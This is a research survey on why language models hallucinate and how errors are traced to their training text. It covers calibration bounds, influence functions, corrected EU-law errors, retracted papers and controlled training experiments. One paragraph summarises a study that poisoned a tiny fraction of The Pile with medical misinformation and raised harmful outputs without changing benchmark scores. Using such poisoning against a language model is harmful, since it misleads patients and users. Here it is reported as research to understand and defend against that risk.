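Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way. They expect more hallucinations when facts can be written in several ways. Varied wording also makes the singleton rate hard to measure in real text. A program that counts sentences would treat a birthday stated in ten different wordings as ten singletons, although the fact appears ten times in the training text.

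The assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern fits birthdays better than it fits most subjects. A model that knows a person's name and occupation can often guess their nationality fairly well, so it should make fewer errors on nationalities missing from its training text than on missing birthdays. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory to cases like this. It assumes that some unseen statements are plausible enough to have a real chance of being true. If that chance is 50%, a model that makes such statements should produce one discovery for every hallucination.

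Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The models identified more materials missing from the training data when a larger share of the chemical systems (combinations of elements) in that data appeared only once. When one of the models was tested on held-out materials from the same database snapshot, both discoveries and hallucinations increased with that share. Discoveries also increased when the researchers kept the number of different chemical systems constant, so variety alone does not explain the increase. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened and the relationship disappeared. The hallucination count may be too high, because they accepted only the exact material in the database, and a different proposal could also have met the requirements.

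The bound applies only to calibrated models, so a model can avoid it by being poorly calibrated. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data will not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

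Das and Srivastava also point out that this framework has no independent notion of truth. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text might contain. If we apply the framework to the real web, a popular misconception counts as a fact, and a model that repeats it has not hallucinated. The bound then covers only the errors that the model itself introduces, not those it inherits from its training text.

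The most important assumption for chatbots is that the model has had no post-training. Post-training often makes models less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards. Post-training can also teach a model to decline questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Both answered slightly under a quarter correctly, so the newer model's lower error rate came almost entirely from declining to answer. Declining to guess also raises the share of a model's errors that come from its training text, if the model still confidently repeats the falsehoods it learned there.

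Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that many models still guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". In their 2025 paper, they proposed deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, though the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.

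### Errors on facts the model could have got right

The theorem about arbitrary facts covers answers missing from the training text, but models also err when the text contains the answer or when they could work it out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted because models process text in multi-letter pieces, and correcting the training text would not change that.

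Limited memory can cause errors even if a model has seen every fact. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that has to store a set of true statements and then judge how likely any given statement is to be true. The training data are perfect, and every statement outside the set counts as false. Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual training loss is to give every true statement the same high confidence and to give that confidence to some false statements too. This works better than forgetting some facts or being less confident about all of them.

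Their result also shows why removing these errors takes so much memory. A model that accepts every true statement and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the false ones needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of that rate takes one more bit. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so even at a very low rate the model would still accept many of them. Guo and Li found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

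A model may have the relevant facts and still choose the wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested this in July 2026 with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist it described. Given only the two names to choose from, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models answered 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%.

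The researchers also asked each model separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both questions correctly. It had answered both wrongly in at most 5.5%. The researchers suggest that a common association in the training text, such as the one between Einstein and special relativity, can override the deciding fact. They could not check this because they had no access to the models' training text. A simple preference for famous names does not fit the results, since the models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

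These results give a rough upper limit on the share of errors inherited from the training text in this test. If a model gives the correct facts when asked directly, its error is unlikely to come from a false statement in that text. At most 20% to 64% of the errors, depending on the model, could therefore be inherited. The true share is probably much lower, because a model can also get a direct question wrong through poor recall or because the fact was missing from its training text.

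## Tracing a model's errors to its training documents

To find out whether a model copied a false answer, researchers can search its training text for the same falsehood. They can do this properly only for the few models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, whose developers publish that text. For other models, they search public corpora that probably overlap with the training text.

Researchers search for the false and the true version of each answer, then read a sample of the matching documents before classifying the errors. They read the sample because a match may be a joke, a denial or a statement about someone else with the same name.

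### What a text search finds and misses

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can search the entire training text of an OLMo model, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It is fast because the developers sorted every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase from the model's answer, the tool finds where the phrase would belong in the sorted list. The entries on either side share the longest opening with the phrase, so a single lookup finds the longest match. The tool repeats this starting from every word in the answer, keeps the matches that contain the rarest words, and displays up to ten documents for each.

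If OLMo answers that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool brings up web pages with those exact words. It would find a false statement just as easily if the page and the model used the same wording, but it would miss a paraphrase or a claim spread over two sentences. It would also match a page that repeats a myth to refute it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

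String searches also handle names badly. A page about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", but searching for "Buffalo" as well would bring in pages about the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) linked about 400 million mentions in the English Wikipedia, including pronouns, to the people, places and things they refer to. More than 97% of the passages retrieved using these links were relevant, even when many were retrieved, compared with as few as 27% for string searches. *LMEnt* also trained twelve small models on the annotated text and recorded which training step introduced each mention. However, these models answered only 7.4% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge, so they are too weak to stand in for a chatbot.

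### Invented packages, meetings and degrees

Ravichander and colleagues traced errors from several kinds of task in HALOGEN, which draws on about 150,000 responses from 14 models. They called an error Type A if the training corpus contained the correct fact, Type B if it contained the incorrect fact or a fact the model took out of context, and Type C if it contained neither.

In one task, models wrote Python programs to answer questions from a programming forum. Such programs usually import packages, collections of code written by other people. Ravichander and colleagues looked up each package in the Python Package Index, the main public list, and counted any missing name as invented. They then searched a corpus for the invented names.

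| Model | Corpus searched | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

With so few names, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 50% for OLMo and 54% to 85% for Llama 3 70B. OLMo is the only one of these models whose developer disclosed its training text. For the Llama and GPT models, two public collections of web pages, C4 and OpenWebText, stand in for the undisclosed corpora. The real corpora are probably much larger, so they may contain more of the names, but finding a name in a stand-in corpus doesn't prove that it was in the model's training text.

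Even when a name appeared in the training text, the text may have been correct. Ravichander and colleagues read matching documents for five names per model. Some names belonged to a file in the programmer's own project, a function inside another package, or a program in a different language. For example, "import my_class" is correct in a project that contains a file called my_class, but the model used the name where no such file existed. Type B therefore includes many errors that correcting the training text would not have prevented.

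Some names were counted as the model's errors because the answer key was wrong. Two of the Llama models were marked as inventing rest_framework, which is the correct import name for a popular package that the index lists as djangorestframework. Ravichander and colleagues found this mismatch between import names and index names among their matches. A better model should invent fewer names while still importing real packages like this one, which may partly explain why the share of names found in C4 rises from 43% to 72% across the Llama models. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the number of names missing from C4 fell from 30 to 8, while the number found there fell only from 31 to 21.

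Another task used questions about famous meetings between people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 answers from each of three models that often described such meetings. They counted an error as Type B if any document mentioned both people, whether or not it described a meeting. Even by this generous standard, few errors had any basis in the corpus. But people rarely write about impossible meetings, so the result is weak evidence about errors on questions about real events.

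The pattern was different when models named the wrong college for US senators. The correct college was often in C4, which suggests the models failed to recall it. An error counted as Type B only if the corpus mentioned the senator together with the wrong college and a sample of ten documents supported the false claim. If 5% of the documents mentioning both made the false claim, a sample of ten would miss it about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

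### Matches that would occur anyway

Some matches will be falsehoods that the model would have guessed anyway. To measure how common these are, researchers could also search for false answers that are equally plausible but that the model did not give. Let $o$ be the share of the model's false answers that appear in the corpus, and let $b$ be the share for the comparison answers. Suppose the training text caused a share $s$ of the errors, all of which leave a match, and the rest match at the background rate $b$. Then

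$$o = s + (1-s)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{o-b}{1-b}$$

If the search finds 40% of the model's false answers and 25% of the comparison answers in the training text, the text caused only about 20% of the errors. HALOGEN makes no such comparison, so its match rates can't be used to calculate the share of errors that came from the training text.

The background rate also rises with the size of the corpus. In trillions of words, almost any plausible name or date will appear somewhere near the subject of the question. Searching a larger corpus therefore finds more of the falsehoods that a model copied, but also more coincidental matches.

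### Estimating which passages influenced an answer

Influence functions are an attempt to measure cause instead of resemblance. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training passage counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a training passage $z_m$ and an answer $z_q$, the estimated effect of adding the passage is

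$$-\nabla L(z_q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. If the gradients of the passage and the answer point in similar directions, training on the passage also makes the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model.

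In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied a version of this method to an entire corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and compared each answer with all 365 million passages. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, even though C4 has only 160 billion tokens, about 3.5% as many as the OLMo search tool covers.

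Passages that stated a fact often affected the model's answer less than other passages did. For each of about 5,400 facts, Chang and colleagues retrieved ten passages with a keyword search and ten with their influence method. The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage, passages from the influence method raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for the keyword search. Part of this difference may arise because a finished model has little left to learn from a passage stating a fact it already knows. The test would then understate what that passage contributed earlier in training.

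They also traced 1,592 of the model's wrong answers. In 28.5% of these cases, at least one of the ten most influential passages supported the answer. But many of the supported answers were not really errors. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais's occupation as comedian and the model answered "actor", but he is both. Usually the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests the model was guessing from associations.

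One of those guesses shows how an error can come from accurate text. The model stated that "Présent" was in English, when the correct answer was French. One of the passages that most influenced this answer was a website notice with repeated statements that an entry was available only in English and various other languages.

The 28.5% is a useful estimate of how often a model's wrong answers have support in its own training text, but it is not a firm upper limit on the share of errors that come from that text. The search covered only ten passages per answer, and an automatic classifier decided whether each one supported the answer. In a manual check, 11% of the passages the classifier had rejected did support the answer, and 13% of those it had accepted did not. The model also answered only 32.4% of the full set of questions correctly. It made many errors that a better model would avoid, which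 may have lowered the share that came from its training text.

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested influence estimates in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They give three reasons: large models require approximations, training may stop before the model has converged, and a change in parameters need not change what the model does. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a way to check such methods on factual errors. The researchers trained models on 900 correct examples mixed with 100 containing errors, so they knew where the errors came from.

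Another way to check influence scores is to remove the documents they rank highest. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and co-workers used influence scores to find the sources of a small model's toxic language. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores reflected common function words and odd words in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When the researchers instead suppressed particular words in context during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. A document can therefore score highly for reasons unrelated to the claim or behaviour under study.

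Matlin and colleagues also point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the mixture of training text are different interventions, and that an estimate of one's effect does not apply to the others. Even an accurate estimate of the effect of deleting a false document would therefore not show the effect of correcting it.

### Errors that official bodies have corrected

Researchers can also start with known errors in documents and look for them in models' answers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used corrections to European Union laws and Internet technical standards, and retractions of scientific papers. For the laws and standards, the official correction gives both the wrong wording and the right one, so the researcher doesn't have to decide what is true.

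The EU publishes corrections to its laws as separate notices and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia searched for the wrong wording in EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law for training models. Gracia could distinguish the wrong wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset still had the wrong wording for 1,989 of them (95.5%). For instance, the French version of one directive gives the minimum period for keeping certain records as one year instead of two.

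The 95.5% is the share of known errors that remain uncorrected in the dataset, not the share of EU law that is wrong. A figure close to 100% is unsurprising, since the dataset contains laws as first published and Gracia found no correction notices in it. Many of the errors are minor. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the provision. Without changes of scope, the most debatable category, the number was 20.

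Copies were much rarer on the wider web. Gracia found at least 124 of 1,764 errors in EU law (7.0%) in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, and 91% of these had copies outside EU websites. A further check reduced the 124 to about 116. In a sample of the related FineWeb corpus, 60 of 2,321 errors in Internet standards (2.6%) appeared on pages collected more than a month after someone had reported the error. A stricter rule, which used the date the correction record was last updated, left only two.

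Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious errors in EU law and put them to five models, with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, without showing them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one, and in one the model replied that it did not know. The other 127 gave one of the two versions, and 57 of these (45%, 95% interval 31–60%) gave the wrong one. The rate was 53% for questions about scope and 32% for the rest, and it did not visibly depend on model size.

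The 45% leaves out more than half of the 295 answers, and the wrong version makes up only 19% of the full set. The figure does not show how often the models inherited an error from their training text, because a model that guessed at random between the two versions would also give the wrong one about half the time. Gracia had no comparison questions about passages that had never needed correcting, so the background rate of such mistakes is unknown. We also don't know whether these five models were trained on the datasets that Gracia searched.

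In a second test, Gracia put the two passages side by side and asked the models which one applied. The models showed little knowledge of which version was valid. They chose the corrected passage in 53% of cases, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly in 99–100% of cases, and the smallest model in 65%. The labels practically gave the answer. They were also in the prompt, so the test doesn't show that adding labels to the training text would help.

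One comparison came closer to testing cause, and it found no effect. Gracia compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that included EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the errors, it should have favoured the wrong wording more often, and Gracia predicted a difference of at least five percentage points. The legal model favoured the wrong wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the prediction. The study therefore has no evidence that the errors in the datasets caused the errors in the answers. This does not rule out inheritance in chatbots, because the legal model is of an older kind that fills in missing words.

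The measurements have other weaknesses. Six of Gracia's quality controls failed. For example, the check on the search of EU law confirmed only 24 of 30 cases. Gracia then changed the search rule and confirmed 30 of 30 in a new sample, so the 95.5% depends on a rule chosen after the first results. A single AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and did all the main reading and judging. Two other AI systems reviewed the severity ratings, but the only human reviewer was a law student who checked the published examples and a few other items. Gracia also has a commercial interest, having co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring instrument and tools for managing company knowledge. The study discloses all of this and includes the data, so other researchers can repeat the checks.

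### Retracted papers

Gracia searched for the retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers in OLMo's Dolma corpus. peS2o contained about 12,200 of the 38,422 papers on the list, roughly one in three. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Later papers may add to the problem, since 53% of a separate random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation a year or more after the retraction.

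A retracted paper may still be accurate. One retracted for plagiarism, for example, may report a sound result. Among the matches in peS2o, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and fabricated or falsified data for 7%. Someone would therefore still have to check which claims in the 12,200 papers are wrong and whether models repeat them.

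Models rarely recognise that a paper has been retracted. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Mike Thelwall gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models could not search the web, but the retractions were all at least nine months older than their training cut-offs. The models described 82–88% of the papers as not retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually wrong.

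The models had apparently learned something about a few of the retractions. All three identified the same 14 papers, while independent guesses would have agreed on fewer than one. For many of the other papers, a model replied only that the abstract did not mention a retraction. It may have been trained on text about the retraction but failed to connect that text with the abstract. In that case, adding retraction notices to the training text would not be enough to prevent the error.

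### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented traceable error is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3 reproduced it when Snoswell and colleagues gave the model excerpts from the papers where the phrase seems to have originated. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper in 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then suggested that it came from a faulty scan of a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" was directly across from "electron microscopy" (Retraction Watch, 2025).

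A second likely source of the phrase is a mistranslation from Farsi. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Both predate GPT-3, so GPT-3 cannot have written the phrase in them.

Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, because GPT-3, the earliest model they found producing it, was trained on that dataset. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In GPT-3.5, completions containing the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

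This is good evidence that the phrase was in GPT-3's training text, because a model is unlikely to produce the same nonsense at the same point by chance. The evidence for how the phrase got there is weaker, because GPT-3 also had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and a larger model can memorise rare phrases that a smaller one does not. The models' answers also can't show how much the scanned articles and the Iranian papers each contributed. Some of the later papers with the phrase may contain text from a language model, but their authors could instead have repeated the translation error or copied the phrase from one another.

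The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was easy to trace because it is so odd. A wrong but ordinary date would not stand out, and many documents could contain it by chance. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* notes that tracing an error this way works only if somebody has already noticed it. The case shows that models can inherit a processing mistake, but not how common such mistakes are.

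### Comparing models before and after they read the text

Fully open models allow a stronger check, because researchers can test saved versions from different points in training. If an error appears soon after the model is trained on a false statement, that statement is a more likely cause than one it was trained on long before or afterwards. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies this idea to how Pythia and OLMo describe themselves. OLMo's base model showed no change over four trillion tokens of the text that was supposed to teach it the behaviour. The study concerns self-descriptions rather than facts, and its counts for OLMo come from an approximate version of the corpus, but its result is a clear reason not to infer a cause just because matching text is present.

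A much smaller study combined a search of the training text with a before-and-after comparison. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, trained an existing model further on 2,274 conversations about studying abroad, all written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the same questions about healthcare, admissions and scholarships, the new model made four confident factual errors and the original made none. All four errors were in the training conversations. In an audit of 40 randomly chosen training answers, 28% to 40% contained an error.

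The errors in Hosen's training data came from a machine, but the same comparison would work for human writing. The original model didn't make the four errors, so it probably wouldn't have made them without the extra training. Some doubt remains because that training may have made the model more likely to give specific answers of any kind, right or wrong. Correcting the four false claims in the conversations and repeating the training would show whether those claims caused the errors.

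## Which false statements a model learns: controlled training experiments

Researchers who train their own model can choose which statements in its training text are false and train a second model on the true versions for comparison. Whether a model learns a falsehood depends largely on how often the training text repeats it and on whether the people who get the fact wrong all make the same mistake.

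Suppose a corpus contains many statements about a fact, and 30% of them are false. A model that gives each version as often as it appears in the text will be wrong 30% of the time, while a model that always gives the most common version will never be wrong. If 60% of the statements repeat a single falsehood, the first model will be wrong 60% of the time and the second will always be wrong. But if that 60% is split equally among three different falsehoods, each makes up 20% of the statements and the truth makes up 40%, so the second model will always be right.

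Most models fall between these extremes, partly because of a setting called temperature. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model has learned for version $i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it gives that version with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the model samples in proportion to what it has learned, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it always chooses the most common version. The table shows the share of false answers, assuming the model has learned the proportions in the text exactly.

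| Statements in the text | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% true, 30% one falsehood | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 40% true, 60% one falsehood | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% true, 20% each of three falsehoods | 60% | 43% | 0% |

These errors are separate from those behind the singleton bound, which concern facts that the text never states.

### Models that outperform the people they imitate

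A model that chooses the most common answer can be more accurate than any of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered a model that learns from several experts who are all equally likely to answer any question. They proved that the model can't beat the best expert if it samples answers in proportion to how often the experts give them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it in effect takes a majority vote, which can beat every expert if they make different mistakes.

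Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in records of online chess games. They trained each model only on games between players rated up to a set limit. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better, which they link to a lack of diversity in its games.

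Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and if players blunder in different ways, the most common move can still be a sensible one. A majority vote would not remove a blunder that most players make, or a falsehood that most documents repeat.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when true and false versions are equally common. The main experiments used small models and 5,000 computer-generated mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

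Researchers usually score such experiments by pairs, counting how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This exaggerates any preference for the truth when an error can take several forms. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% evenly among 12 possible errors. Each error then gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the problem generator could produce. If the correct solution has probability $c$ and the $n$ possible wrong ones have probabilities $w_1$ to $w_n$, the correct solution's share is

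$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

On this measure, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its text scores 50%.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability against random errors. It received 77.6% when compared with only the one error that the corpus contained, and it won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons. The last two measures make its advantage over 50% look three to four times as large as it was.

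The models showed no preference for the truth when the false solutions followed a consistent rule. The correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on the size of the model. The shortfall from 50% arose mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results, with the correct solution getting 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a consistent rule. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% against this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

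When the errors were consistent, the models tended to favour whichever solution was more common. They favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Correct solutions did better when the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the text.

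Splitting probability among many errors distorts the pairwise score, but it also affects the answers users see. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most likely next character, the one trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems and the one trained on errors that followed a consistent rule solved 35.5%. Some of that gap may exist only because no single random error was common enough to be chosen. That part still counts, because a falsehood that never becomes the model's answer is not an inherited error.

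In another experiment, the errors varied predictably, with one digit in the problem determining which of several wrong solutions the text contained. The correct solution's share fell to 43–45% in the larger models, compared with 54.5–56.8% when the errors were random. It is unclear whether the models learned the false pattern or just became less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov gives a detailed comparison for only one model size, in which the correct solution was still more likely than the wrong one that the pattern produced.

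Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper. The first was that training favours the truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe. This claim rested on pairwise scores, which rose from 47% to 79% when the text used two false rules instead of one, but the correct solution's share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. The second was that models favour a consistent falsehood over the truth when the two are equally common. The third was that models of every size favour the truth over random errors. The title's reference to compression is therefore an interpretation that the experiments did not confirm.

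Below 86 million parameters, the main experiment found no preference for the truth, but the measure is biased against small models because they give a lot of probability to solutions that never appear in the training text. In a related test, the smallest model scored only 64.1% even when its training text contained no false rule. The experiments on models with over a billion parameters used only two training runs for most conditions. Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of generated mathematics. Krestnikov also changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the change was consistent, such as "Japan" for every "France", the models again showed no preference for the truth. Random changes allowed too many possible errors to give a usable result. Krestnikov is the sole author and makes no claims about commercial models.

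### False statements about real subjects

A model that has learned a fact can later learn a false version of it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on true and false statements about 52 subjects, including the false statement that the capital of France is Marseille.

| False share of the added text | Answers giving the false version |
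|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25–35% of answers usually matched neither version. The share of false answers rose fairly steadily with the share of false text, which looks more like proportional sampling than a majority vote. But that is an average over many facts, and the models' preferences often stayed stable for long periods of training and then changed abruptly.

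The added text in that experiment dealt only with the tested facts. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular and much broader training corpus, with medical misinformation. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

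An effect from one token in 100,000 is consistent with the frequency arithmetic, which depends on the false share of the statements about a given fact, not of the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 4 million about one treatment. If false claims about that treatment replace 0.001% of the corpus, all of it text on other subjects, they add 1 million tokens and make up 20% of the text about the treatment. The experiment shows that a model can learn falsehoods about a narrow subject from a corpus that is almost entirely accurate. Because the researchers chose the misinformation and its amount, the experiment does not show how often this happens with ordinary human mistakes.

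In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used real published falsehoods. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, people claimed in Facebook posts that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text in the same positions. The posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained three models for each condition and gave each 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing.

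Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected text and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Inherited error is defined relative to corrected text, so $I(f) = 15/36 - 3/36$, or about 0.33, which means roughly 12 of the 15 false answers were inherited. This estimate is rough because the count for individual models trained on the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers.

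Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 13 or 18, so searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. To find out what caused the models to learn the false story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183. Passages that described charges over deliberately lit fires led to no false claims of arrests, even with the wrong number.

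Some of the wrong numbers did not come from the posts. When asked how many people had been charged, models that had been trained on neutral text and had not seen the posts often answered 133. At the end of training, no model gave the correct answer of 24, not even those trained on the corrected posts.

A direct question can also give a misleading idea of how far a falsehood affects a model's other answers. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 statements about each of several capital cities, either all true or all false. After training on false statements, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then asked the models yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and applied a fixed rule to the answers to select one of eight cities as the capital. This method selected the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after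 training on false statements than after training on true ones.

However, in seven of the eight models, the share of correct choices fell by more than the share of choices of the false capital rose. For Gemma-2-9B, correct choices fell by 26.4 points and choices of the false capital rose by 10.3, so most of the lost accuracy came from choosing cities that the training text had never called the capital. Correct text would have prevented many of these errors, but they don't count as inherited because they don't repeat a falsehood from the training text. The inherited share can therefore understate the harm that false text does.

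### Source quality and source labels

Text can reduce a model's factual knowledge without being false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with text that contained little useful knowledge, which they called "junk". With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of about 20 for facts that appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. A developer who filters out poor web pages may therefore improve a model's recall of rare facts, even if those pages contain no false statements.

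Labeling the useful text can undo much of this damage. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same marker in front of every useful passage, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the models were never given the marker's meaning. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which used real web addresses as labels, notes that the earlier test had only two synthetic sources. The marker in that test also separated useful text from junk, not true statements from false ones.

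Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing reliability. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about these people and on tagged statements about whom each alias stood for. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with another tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on tagged statements about new aliases, without any questions. The model learned more from the new statements that had the reliable tag.

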